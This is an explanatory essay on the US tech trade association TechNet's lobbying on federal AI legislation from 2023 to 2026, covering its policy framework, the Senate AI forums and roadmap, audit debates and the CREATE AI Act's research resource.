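# TechNet and AI legislation in Congress, 2023 to 2025

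## TechNet and what it asked Congress to do about AI

TechNet is a US trade association of technology chief executives and senior executives. It lobbies Congress, federal agencies and all fifty state legislatures on issues including tax, immigration and drones. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, members of Congress began drafting many bills on artificial intelligence, and TechNet set out to influence their contents.

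John Doerr, the chairman of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, co-founded TechNet in 1997, and Linda Moore is its president and chief executive. Pluribus News, an outlet that covers state politics, has put the membership at nearly 90 companies. Members in 2024 included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to *Big Tech Ramps Up Lobbying as Industry Seeks to Thwart Legislation* (2024), an analysis by Issue One, a political reform group that wants tighter rules on social media. TechNet also describes its size by the number of people its members employ, but its figures vary. TechNet (2023) gave more than five million in a May letter to two senators and more than 4.5 million in a comment to the White House six weeks later. TechNet (2026) again gives more than five million in its current principles. These figures count the member companies' employees, who had no vote on TechNet's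 positions.

### How TechNet lobbies

Most of TechNet's work is ordinary lobbying. Its *Benefits of Membership* page for prospective members lists meetings, letters, testimony at hearings, policy roundtables and fundraising events. TechNet also endorses bills by name, which lets a sponsor show colleagues some industry support and requires very little of TechNet.

Every spring TechNet brings senior executives to Washington for a lobby day. In March 2026 they met nearly 40 members of Congress. These included Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and Haley Stevens, the senior Democrat on its research subcommittee, where much AI legislation starts (TechNet, 2026). TechNet says that at another lobby day Aparna Bawa, the chief operating officer of Zoom and chair of TechNet's Executive Council, led meetings with White House officials and House and Senate leaders from both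 parties.

In July 2023 TechNet announced "AI for America", a $25 million campaign to promote the benefits of AI. It opened with an event in a Senate office building, where the speakers included Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and a research director from Google DeepMind. Moore complained that too much of the public conversation had been about hypotheticals. Axios' *TechNet launches $25M AI education campaign* (2023) said the industry had to convince people that AI isn't all scary if it wanted to head off onerous legislation. The campaign's later activity is consistent with that aim. In early 2024 TechNet extended the campaign's advertisements to states whose legislatures were considering AI bills. It also sponsored a Washington Post event under the campaign's name, at which Moore interviewed Representative Anna Eshoo about one of Eshoo's bills, which TechNet supported.

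Federal law makes lobbying organisations report their spending every quarter. Issue One's *Social Media Platforms Assemble Influence Army in DC* used those filings to put TechNet's total for 2023 at more than $3 million, over $1 million above the group's previous record. For the first nine months of 2024, Issue One counted $2.1 million, 8 percent more than in the same months of 2023. These figures imply that TechNet spent roughly $1 million in the last quarter of 2023, well above its usual rate. Most of the Senate's AI forums and President Biden's executive order on AI came in that quarter, so AI may explain part of the increase. But the filings give one total for all subjects, so outsiders can't tell how much TechNet spent on AI.

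These sums are modest compared with what TechNet's own members spend. Meta spent $18.9 million in the same nine months of 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet spent $440,000 and Meta nearly $6 million, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). TechNet's political action committee, the fund through which it gives to candidates, spent only $45,466 in the whole 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Technology Network (Technet) Federal Pac*.

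The filings do at least record the subjects TechNet lobbied on. In its U.S. Senate *Lobbying Report* (2025) for April to June 2025, TechNet listed AI, the AI Safety Institute (a federal office that tests AI models) and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared federal service that gives researchers computing power and data. A year later, in its *Lobbying Report* (2026), TechNet still listed AI and the NAIRR, but it had removed the institute and added copyright issues related to AI.

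### Some legislative terms

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to one or more committees that handle the subject. Most bills go no further because the committee never acts on them. If the chair wants a bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. For a bill to become law, both chambers must pass identical text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Each Congress lasts two years. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

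A law that sets up a program, called an authorization, usually provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate act that Congress is supposed to pass every year, so a program can exist in law and have nothing to spend. An agency can also run a pilot out of its general budget without a law that names the program, but a later administration can then close it fairly easily.

Federal preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can write it narrowly, letting states add stricter rules, or broadly, barring them from doing so.

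The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system over its life. NIST has no power to punish companies that follow only part of it or none.

### The October 2023 framework

TechNet released its Federal AI Policy Framework in late October 2023, a few days before Biden signed his executive order on AI. Doerr and Steve Case, another member of the Executive Council, had already spoken at one of the Senate forums. The framework is only a few pages long, but it is the fullest statement of what TechNet wanted from Washington in this period.

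Its main idea is that the law should forbid a harmful result and leave the tool alone. An employer may not reject applicants because of their race, and it makes no difference whether a manager or a model does the rejecting. So TechNet wanted new rules only where existing law leaves a gap, only for "known or rationally-anticipated harms", and only in proportion to the risk of the particular use. On top of that it made some specific requests:

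- A central coordinator for the federal government's own use of AI, who would also keep AI rules consistent across agencies. TechNet did not say what powers this official would need to overrule an agency that disagreed.
- A national privacy law for consumer data.
- Disclosure to users when AI has generated the content they see. TechNet supported this in principle, but added that companies were still researching how to label content and when a label is appropriate, so it did not ask for a mandate.
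- A NAIRR that Congress would both authorize and fund. Here the wording is about as firm as it gets: Congress "must" do it.
- A visa for foreign students who earn a master's degree or higher in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at a US university. TechNet's supporting figure was that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 top US AI companies.

TechNet also wanted a consistent federal approach that would prevent a "patchwork" of state laws, and it later went further and openly demanded preemption.

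TechNet's request for a privacy law changed during 2023. In May it told the senators that a privacy law should come before any AI legislation. By July it was asking for the privacy law to pass as part of an AI law or at the same time. In October it called a privacy law an "essential component" of AI policy, without saying which should come first. The May request would have greatly slowed AI legislation, since Congress had tried and failed for years to pass a general privacy law. TechNet may have stopped asking for the privacy law to come first because that had become unrealistic, with senators already holding forums on AI.

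TechNet opposed mandatory independent audits and private rights of action, which let individuals sue a company for breaking a law instead of leaving enforcement to the government. It wanted new disclosure duties to apply only to a small class of high-risk applications.

### Two companies under the framework

The table shows what two hypothetical companies would have to disclose if Congress had adopted TechNet's framework as written. One is a retailer that uses a model to rank job applicants. The other is a developer that trains a very capable general model, which can write software, answer questions in biology and run as an agent.

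| Duty | Retailer with a hiring model | Developer of a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing civil rights law | Yes | Mainly through its own hiring and other regulated uses |
| New bias rules specific to AI | No | No |
| New disclosures to users or regulators | Probably not | Only for certain high-risk uses |
| Independent audit | No | No |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Outsiders' reports of vulnerabilities | No duty | Voluntary |
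| Lawsuits by individuals under a new AI law | No | No |
| National privacy law | Yes, once Congress passes one | Yes, once Congress passes one |

The retailer would probably not have a duty to disclose under TechNet's test. That duty applies only if the system's failure or misuse would be reasonably likely to deprive someone of life or liberty or have significant legal effects, and only if no existing regulatory structure covers the situation. Losing a job might well count as a significant legal effect, but the second condition isn't met because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act already covers employment. TechNet treated further obligations in this area as duplicates.

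This is reasonable for liability, since a rejected applicant can already bring a discrimination claim. But someone who never learns that a model ranked them, or how it ranked other people, may not know they have a claim and has little to put in a complaint. A disclosure duty would give applicants that information, which existing law mostly doesn't. TechNet's test does not distinguish between whether existing law prohibits discrimination in hiring and whether it gives applicants a way to detect it.

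The framework is harder to apply to developers, because it attaches duties to uses and a general-purpose model has no single use. If a bank builds a lending tool on the model, lending law applies to the bank. If someone uses the model to help break into a hospital's computers, that person has committed a crime, but no sector regulator was responsible for checking the model beforehand. This looks like a gap that TechNet's own gap-filling principle would allow a rule to address, but TechNet did not propose one. It supported the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, under which developers of models beyond the existing frontier agreed to let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. It also warned that overly broad requirements for government approval would entrench the leading companies. That is a fair objection to licensing but a weaker one to disclosure requirements.

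### Are mandatory audits premature?

TechNet gave three reasons for calling mandatory third-party audits premature, most fully in its July 2023 comment to the White House. First, it argued that AI auditing lacked a well-established credential system like the one in financial services, so nobody could tell competent auditors from incompetent ones. Second, it argued that forcing companies to open their systems before the market matured could expose trade secrets, endanger national security and produce inaccurate reports. Third, it argued that some sophisticated developers' internal audit programs "far surpass" anything an outsider could offer, because internal auditors know the specific use and test against the standards that fit it.

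One objection is that each developer would then choose its own tests, run them, decide whether a bad result should delay a product, and keep the report. TechNet's claim about quality doesn't resolve this, because an internal team may have more skill and better access than any outsider and still report to executives who want to release the product. Large financial companies have internal auditors, but the law still requires them to hire external ones. TechNet also cited no evidence for the comparison, such as a study or a named program.

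The argument about secrets concerns how to run an audit, and it supports rules on how auditors handle what they see. Accountants and bank examiners read confidential material all the time. The rules for AI audits would have to be strict, because leaking model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is probably more dangerous than leaking a ledger.

That leaves credentials, which I take to be TechNet's best point in 2023.

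Requiring audits without setting a standard for auditors encourages companies to look for a lenient auditor. But the history of financial auditing, which TechNet used as its comparison, only partly supports TechNet's position. States had licensed accountants for decades when Congress began requiring independent audits of companies that sell shares to the public, in the 1930s. But Congress did not create a federal body to inspect the auditors until 2002, after the Enron scandal. The oversight TechNet cited as a model developed largely after the audit requirement, and partly because of it.

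TechNet has since changed its argument against mandatory audits. In its principles of January 2026, it still calls them premature, but it has dropped the passages about credentials and superior in-house programs. It now objects that technical standards for audits, and procedures for checking systems against them, do not yet exist. TechNet supports a federal role in developing those standards through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. This is a better argument because the missing work could be finished, but TechNet sets no date for finishing it and no test for when the standards would be good enough.

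In June 2026 Obernolte, who was the guest at TechNet's 2023 launch event, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to obtain audits from designated "Independent Verification Organizations", according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). Designation is a form of credentialing, so the draft would create the missing credentialing system and the audit mandate together. It also includes civil penalties and would preempt certain state AI laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), which notes early opposition from some groups.

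On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This is close to the uniform, risk-based regime TechNet had asked for since 2023, but it includes the audits TechNet had opposed. It is unclear whether enough competent auditors exist, and a designation scheme could become a formality if developers pick and pay their own auditors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it passed, a large enough developer of a general model would need an independent audit, but the retailer with the hiring model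 would not, because the bill covers only frontier AI.

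## The Senate forums of 2023 and the roadmap of May 2024

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, announced the SAFE Innovation Framework, a statement of goals for AI legislation. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability. According to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for the subject. He promised a series of "AI Insight Forums" where invited experts would talk to senators.

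In a statement from Linda Moore, TechNet called the framework "thoughtful" and asked that any safeguards respond to "specific known consumer harms". Four months later, it also accepted rules against harms that people could reasonably anticipate. The difference matters most for very capable models, because the worst harms that researchers predicted from them had not yet happened in 2023.

### Nine closed meetings

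Schumer ran the forums with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The guest numbers below come from Miller's attendance lists.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
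| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |

That makes 165 seats, the same total as in *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023). A few people came twice and are counted twice, including Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

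The organizers admitted other senators and Senate staff but not the public or the press. More than 65 senators came to the opening forum, where they could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent." Schumer's office posted many guests' written statements online, including what they asked for. But outsiders can't see how the senators reacted, so it is hard to show that any one guest changed the outcome.

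TechNet itself was not represented at the forums. Moore is on none of the attendance lists, although the heads of two other technology trade associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Consumer Technology Association, each attended a forum. But TechNet's members were well represented. The chief executives of Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI attended the opening forum, and Miller notes that three more members, Accenture, Indeed and Mastercard, sent executives to the workforce forum.

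### Doerr and Case at the innovation forum

John Doerr and Steve Case spoke at the second forum. Beforehand, TechNet released a statement that applauded the senators for inviting them and linked to their remarks. Neither man mentioned TechNet in his written statement. Doerr wrote as chairman of Kleiner Perkins, and Case as chairman of Revolution, his investment firm.

Doerr (2023), in *Written Statement by John Doerr*, mostly asked for public money. He wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double annually until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026. That target came from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created. He also wanted Congress to fund the unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, to authorize and fund the NAIRR, and to make businesses of every size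 eligible to use it. On immigration, he proposed to "staple a green card" to the diploma of every graduate student in computer science, citing the same figure on immigrant founders that TechNet used in its framework.

His last request concerned antitrust. Investors in a startup usually get their money out when it sells shares to the public or when a bigger company buys it. Doerr reported that 836 startups were acquired in 2019 and only 82 went public. He complained that proposals to change antitrust rules were already making acquisitions harder.

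Case (2023), in *Written Statement by Steve Case*, asked for the rest of the $10 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act had authorized for regional technology hubs, of which Congress had appropriated only 5 percent. He also warned the senators to "tread lightly" on slowing open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and urged them to ensure that big technology companies gave others open access. As an example, he argued that the breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly, and a rule making phone companies open their networks, had given AOL, the internet company he co-founded, a chance to compete.

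This request fits poorly with TechNet's membership, which includes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and TechNet did not make it in its framework. Doerr and Case also had different concerns about competition, as Doerr wanted big companies to remain free to buy small ones, while Case wanted to stop them from crowding small ones out. It seems better to treat the two statements as personal submissions by people close to TechNet than as TechNet's testimony.

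Their less contentious requests were common. Rafael Reif, a former president of MIT, asked the same forum for more federal research money and policies to attract foreign talent (*Statement of Rafael Reif*, 2023). Industry guests that day talked largely about research funding. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Miller's outlet that this seemed to appeal to Schumer.

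### The elections letter

TechNet sent its own submission to the four organizers on 7 November, the day before the elections forum. The letter (TechNet, 2023) passed on comments it had sent to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. A doctrine against "fraudulent misrepresentation" already restricts what candidates may do to their opponents, and TechNet wanted the FEC to clarify that the doctrine covers deliberately deceptive AI content. In TechNet's accompanying statement, Moore said the prohibition should extend to state races, which the letter did not mention.

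The proposal was sensible but narrow. It applied only to candidates and their agents, so it would not have covered a foreign government, an anonymous account or an activist group working alone. It also imposed no duties on the companies that make AI tools or host what people create with them.

At the forum, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law described how two activists placed 85,000 automated calls during the 2020 election, mostly to Black voters, to scare people out of voting by mail. Hewitt feared that AI would let such people pick their targets better and clone a trusted person's voice. TechNet's rule would not have helped, because the callers were not a campaign and they lied about the consequences of voting by mail, not about an opposing candidate.

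Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, had a broader bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. It would ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political ads, and Microsoft endorsed it that November. When her committee prepared to mark up that bill and others in May 2024, TechNet's *Letter to Senate Rules Committee AI and Elections* (2024) again put forward the comments to the FEC. The committee sent three election bills to the full Senate.

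### What the senators recommended

The four organizers, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. It is a 31-page list of recommendations to Senate committees and the executive branch. The senators wrote that the forums had helped them find areas of consensus, but did not credit any recommendation to a particular guest.

They recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI innovation, the figure Doerr had quoted from the 2021 commission. They wanted emergency appropriations to cover the gap between that level and current spending. Schumer said a similar amount could go to defense, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

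The senators asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law, and to fund the NAIRR and expand it so that all 50 states could take part. They wanted money for the AI Safety Institute and for NIST's neglected buildings, though they did not ask Congress to establish the institute in law. They also sought funding for Case's technology hubs and for an "AI-ready data" initiative to make government data easier to use. TechNet had requested the initiative under nearly the same name.

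The roadmap encouraged legislation on worker retraining and called for companies to consult unions when developing and deploying AI. It also asked committees to consider better immigration rules for highly skilled STEM workers. It went further on privacy, supporting a "strong comprehensive" federal law that would cover consumer rights, data security and data brokers. The elections section was weaker. It encouraged work on watermarking, which embeds a detectable signal in AI-generated content, and on records of where content came from. It asked companies to adopt protections before the November election but proposed no ban on deceptive content.

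Like TechNet, the senators thought that existing law should apply to high-risk uses of AI, that committees should look for gaps in it, and that any new requirements should come case by case. But they added that regulators must be able to get the information they need to enforce existing law. They wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how the system works. Under this approach, a civil rights agency could have examined the model that the hypothetical retailer uses to rank job applicants. The senators also asked committees to consider best practices for when a company should disclose that its product uses AI, so the applicants might have learned of the model too.

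The roadmap differed more from TechNet's framework on general-purpose models. TechNet wanted rules to depend on how a system is used, while the senators favored a risk regime based on what it can do. They asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. Under that approach, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would face requirements even if its developer sold it as an office assistant. This would address the gap in TechNet's framework, but the senators only asked committees to study the approach.

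### TechNet's requests beside the roadmap

| TechNet's request | The roadmap's text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize and fund the NAIRR | Pass the CREATE AI Act and fund it | Adopted |
| Support worker training | Develop legislation on training and retraining | Adopted |
| National privacy law | Supports one; nothing on overriding state privacy laws | Adopted |
| Visa for STEM graduates of US universities | Consider better immigration rules for skilled STEM workers; no specific visa | Partly adopted |
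| New rules only to fill gaps, according to the risk of the use | Same approach for high-risk uses, plus a regime based on capabilities | Partly adopted |
| No mandatory independent audits | Develop auditing standards; no audit mandate, but possible mandatory evaluations | Partly adopted |
| Ban on deceptive AI content from candidates | Watermarking and voluntary protections | Absent |
| No private rights of action | Consider liability standards and how to enforce them | Absent |
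| A federal framework to prevent a patchwork of state laws | Nothing on preempting state AI laws | Absent |
| Central coordinator for federal AI policy | No such office | Absent |

TechNet did best on spending and programs. It got much less on private lawsuits and state laws, where it wanted Congress to protect companies. TechNet lost little from the senators' silence on lawsuits, because nobody would gain a new right to sue under a federal AI law unless Congress passed one. But states could keep passing their own AI laws, and each one added to the patchwork that TechNet was complaining about.

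TechNet welcomed the roadmap without reservations. In its response, it praised the proposed funding for the NAIRR, the AI Safety Institute, the technology hubs and NIST's laboratories, along with the passages on training and foreign talent. Moore did not mention state laws, liability or the capability-based regime. She credited the roadmap with acknowledging the need to stop candidates and their agents from releasing misleading AI content, but that was TechNet's own proposal and does not appear in the roadmap's elections section.

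TechNet had access to policymakers while the senators were writing the roadmap. On 10 April, five weeks before publication, its executives held their lobby day and took their AI recommendations to senators, representatives and administration officials. But most of what TechNet praised in the roadmap can be explained without lobbying. Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024) names Heinrich and Rounds as sponsors of the CREATE AI Act, and Young was another, so three of the four senators who wrote the roadmap were endorsing their own bill. Schumer and Young had also led the effort to create the technology hubs, as Case acknowledged in his statement, and the $32 billion target was more than two years old.

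TechNet was also one of many groups trying to influence Congress. OpenSecrets, which tracks lobbying, counted 460 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before, according to Roll Call. The overlap between TechNet's requests and the roadmap shows at most that TechNet may have made the senators more confident that industry would support their spending plans.

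### The criticism and the senators' reply

Critics said the forums favored industry. The criticism best fit the opening session, where Miller estimated that around 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies. Later forums were more mixed. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including unions and think tanks) and 14 from academia. The last forum, on national security, was lopsided again, with two civil society groups and one union among its 21 guests.

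Five days after the roadmap came out, a coalition of critics published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). EPIC (2024), a privacy group, said that it and 52 other organizations and advocates were behind the report. The coalition put the tech industry's share of forum participants at 41 percent, citing Miller's tracker. That figure matches Miller's numbers after six forums, so it may leave out the last three. With or without those three, industry was the largest group but not a majority.

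Attendance is a weak measure of influence. At the forum on high-impact uses, sixteen guests shared two hours, or less than eight minutes each. Dominique Harrison, a researcher on racial equity, told Miller's outlet there wasn't enough time to return to discrimination in banking. Several people in the room said that the chief executive of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of speaking time.

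The coalition's larger complaint was that the senators had offered public money for AI without committing to any binding rules. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the law to require audits of algorithmic decisions, notice to people when AI makes decisions about them, and a human alternative. TechNet had opposed mandatory audits and wanted to limit new disclosure requirements to a few high-risk uses.

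The roadmap's wording supports much of this complaint. The senators named programs and bills when they asked for money, but on rules they mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" whether any were needed, with privacy as the main exception. The coalition did overstate the funding commitment when it wrote that the roadmap "pledges" $32 billion. Four senators can't pledge federal money, and the spending, like the rules, depended on later acts of Congress.

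Schumer answered that the guests had come "from all walks of life", including civil rights groups, labor and critics of AI, according to KUOW's *Bipartisan group of senators unveil plan to tackle artificial intelligence*. He told reporters that the group had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that he expected the committees to produce bipartisan bills that Congress could pass before the end of the year. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap*, he stressed that both Republicans in the group supported the funding.

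Mike Capps, the head of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, defended holding the forums behind closed doors. He told Lazzaro that the senators asked well-informed questions and that nobody was performing for television, while about 80 congressional staff took notes. His account is plausible, and it describes a real advantage over many televised hearings. But the organizers could have kept much of that advantage by publishing transcripts a few weeks later.

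Schumer was right that committees write the bills. About two months after the roadmap, he reported in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts* that the Commerce and Homeland Security committees had begun marking up AI legislation. But the coalition had a good answer to this defense, because Schumer, as majority leader, decided which of the committees' bills would reach the Senate floor.

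## The CREATE AI Act and the National AI Research Resource

TechNet and the Senate roadmap both supported the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, but Congress did not pass it. Meanwhile, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, has built a smaller version without this legislation.

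### The computing shortage and the 2023 plan

Most universities can't afford the computing power and data that advanced AI research requires. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) estimates that training a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) cost about $50,000, and that training one with 1.5 billion cost about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion. Researchers who want to work on large models therefore have a strong reason to leave universities for companies, and those who stay have trouble checking companies' claims about their products.

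Congress ordered the report in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. They included Andrew Moore, a Google Cloud executive, and Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), which had led the call for a national research cloud.

The National AI Research Resource would cost an estimated $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, and most of the rest would pay an organization to run the service. At full capacity, 150,000 researchers could each have 1,000 hours a year on a machine with four AI chips, or about six weeks of continuous use. The total cost works out to roughly $2,900 per researcher per year.

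The plan was modest compared with private investment in AI, which the report put at about $93.5 billion in 2021, more than 200 times the NAIRR's planned annual budget. University groups could have used the NAIRR to test existing models, adapt them and train smaller ones, but they could not have kept pace with the leading companies.

### How the bill would work

The current House version is the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would give NSF one year to set up the NAIRR and would divide the work among three bodies:

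- A steering subcommittee of federal agencies, chaired by the director of the White House science office, would approve the operating plan, review the budget and choose the measures of success.
- An office inside NSF, with at least three full-time employees, would oversee the service from day to day.
- A nongovernmental organization would run it. NSF's office would choose this operator by competition, review its work every year and replace it if the work was unsatisfactory.

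The CREATE AI Act would let researchers, teachers and students use the NAIRR if they were based in the United States and belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency or a federally funded research center. Small businesses would qualify only if they had received federal funding. NSF and the White House science office could admit other kinds of organizations later. The bill would exclude anyone who works for the government of China or of a few other countries.

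Users would get computing time on dedicated machines and commercial clouds, along with datasets, access to AI models, training, and testbeds for evaluating AI systems. The operator could charge fees but would have to offer a free tier. It would also have to reserve a "significant percentage" of computing time for projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security or trustworthiness, and favor them when time ran short. The bill does not define "significant percentage."

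It also supplies no money. It names no sum, and it makes the whole list of resources "subject to the availability of appropriations".

Suppose three researchers at a state university want to know whether medical chatbots give worse advice to patients who write in Spanish. They would qualify as users. The bill leaves the application process to the operator, but the NAIRR task force described how it might work. The group would first file a short "startup" request for about $1,000 worth of computing, and the operator's staff would answer within two weeks. The researchers could use this computing to debug their code and estimate how much time the full study would need.

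The researchers would then send a longer proposal to a review panel that met every quarter. The panel could approve the request, reduce it, reject it or direct the group to a different machine. Because the study concerns safety, it would have an advantage over a project on, for example, video compression. If the award was too small, the group could buy more computing time, and if it already had a federal research grant, the agency could add computing credits to that grant. But if Congress appropriated nothing, the researchers might wait a long time for a share of whatever resources NSF could find elsewhere.

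The main change in the 2025 text was a new one-sentence section that lets the NAIRR accept cash, services and property from the private sector, with no conditions on the donors. The sponsors said this would avoid a "massive new federal expenditure", according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The association, which represents computing researchers, doubted that donations could replace federal money. It warned that without an appropriation NSF would have to pay for the NAIRR from its other programs, when the agency already expected deep cuts.

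### TechNet's two letters

On 15 November 2023, TechNet and 12 other organizations wrote to House members asking them to cosponsor the bill. Chamber of Progress (2023) published the letter, whose signers include several technology trade groups as well as the Federation of American Scientists and IEEE-USA, an engineers' association. The bill's lead House sponsor was Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, whom Moore interviewed at the Washington Post event.

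By the following September the bill had 67 House cosponsors. The letter may have helped, but many of them would have signed on anyway because the bill was easy to support and had sponsors from both parties.

The second letter, dated 26 September 2024, had 14 signatories, and TechNet says it leads the coalition. It was addressed to Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. The signatories asked them to pass the bill on its own or add it to "must-pass" legislation, such as the annual defense authorization, which Congress can't easily let fail. Nine organizations signed both letters. The new signatories included the Computing Research Association and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards. The letter, as published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), repeats most of the first letter's case.

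Both letters argued that the NAIRR would reduce the "prohibitively expensive" cost of starting AI research for students and entrepreneurs. This is right about universities, as the training estimates show. It is much less convincing about entrepreneurs, because a typical startup has no federal funding and would not qualify. Stanford HAI (2022) counted 31.7 million small businesses in the United States and only 5,000 to 7,000 awards a year from the two main federal programs for small-business research. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because most small businesses have no interest in AI research, but few AI startups would qualify. Doerr had asked the Senate forum to make businesses of every size eligible, but the bill's eligibility rules are much narrower.

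**Innovation beyond Silicon Valley.** The 2024 letter added that the NAIRR would spread innovation to more of the country. A free national service should help, and NSF's pilot has reached all 50 states. But the bill reserves computing time by topic and sets nothing aside for poorer universities or particular regions. Large research universities have staff who help write proposals and researchers who have used supercomputers, so they could win much of the computing time unless the operator favored other applicants. The NAIRR task force had wanted the operator to pay particular attention to underserved communities.

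The letters' weakest argument, at least as they made it, was about competition with China. The 2023 letter cited a forecast by IDC, a market research firm, that China would invest $27 billion a year in AI by 2026. The 2024 letter replaced this with a newer forecast of $38 billion by 2027, "nearly 10% of all global investment". If that is correct, more than 90 percent of the spending would happen outside China, so the forecast is little evidence that the United States is falling behind. Neither letter gave an American figure for comparison.

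The forecasts also measure spending rather than the access to computing that the NAIRR would give researchers. IDC's guide covers spending on AI hardware, software and services, so it would include a Shanghai bank's purchase of a customer service system. It provides little evidence about whether Chinese academics have better access to computing than American ones.

TechNet's coalition would have done better to use the NAIRR task force's evidence, which at least concerns research. The task force reported that authors based in China had overtaken Americans in citations of AI journal articles, although American conference papers remained the most cited.

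### Two Congresses, no law

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, and the House Science Committee followed on 11 September. The second letter went out two weeks later, with little more than three months of the Congress left. Despite the letter and Schumer's support, the bill lapsed without passing when the Congress ended in January 2025. The Computing Research Association wrote afterwards that the bill had support from both parties but needed to be part of a larger package to pass, which suggests that the obstacle was more a lack of floor time than a lack of votes.

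Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in the House on 26 March 2025, after Eshoo had retired. Heinrich, Young and Rounds introduced the Senate version with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, on 29 April 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0, after making technical changes and adding a requirement that the NAIRR's resources work together. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports Obernolte's argument that, without the bill, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. The Great American AI Act, his broader draft with Trahan, would also put the NAIRR into law.

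TechNet endorsed the CREATE AI Act again that month, in a list of nine bills on AI, energy and training. TechNet seems to have been less prominent in this round than in 2024. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) names three endorsers, including the Information Technology Industry Council, a rival trade association, but not TechNet. ASME's account of the Senate bill also mentions the council but not TechNet, though both lists may be incomplete.

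As of early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no action after the committee vote. It listed 35 sponsors, about half as many as the earlier bill had, and 26 of them were Democrats. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse a second time.

### What NSF built without the law

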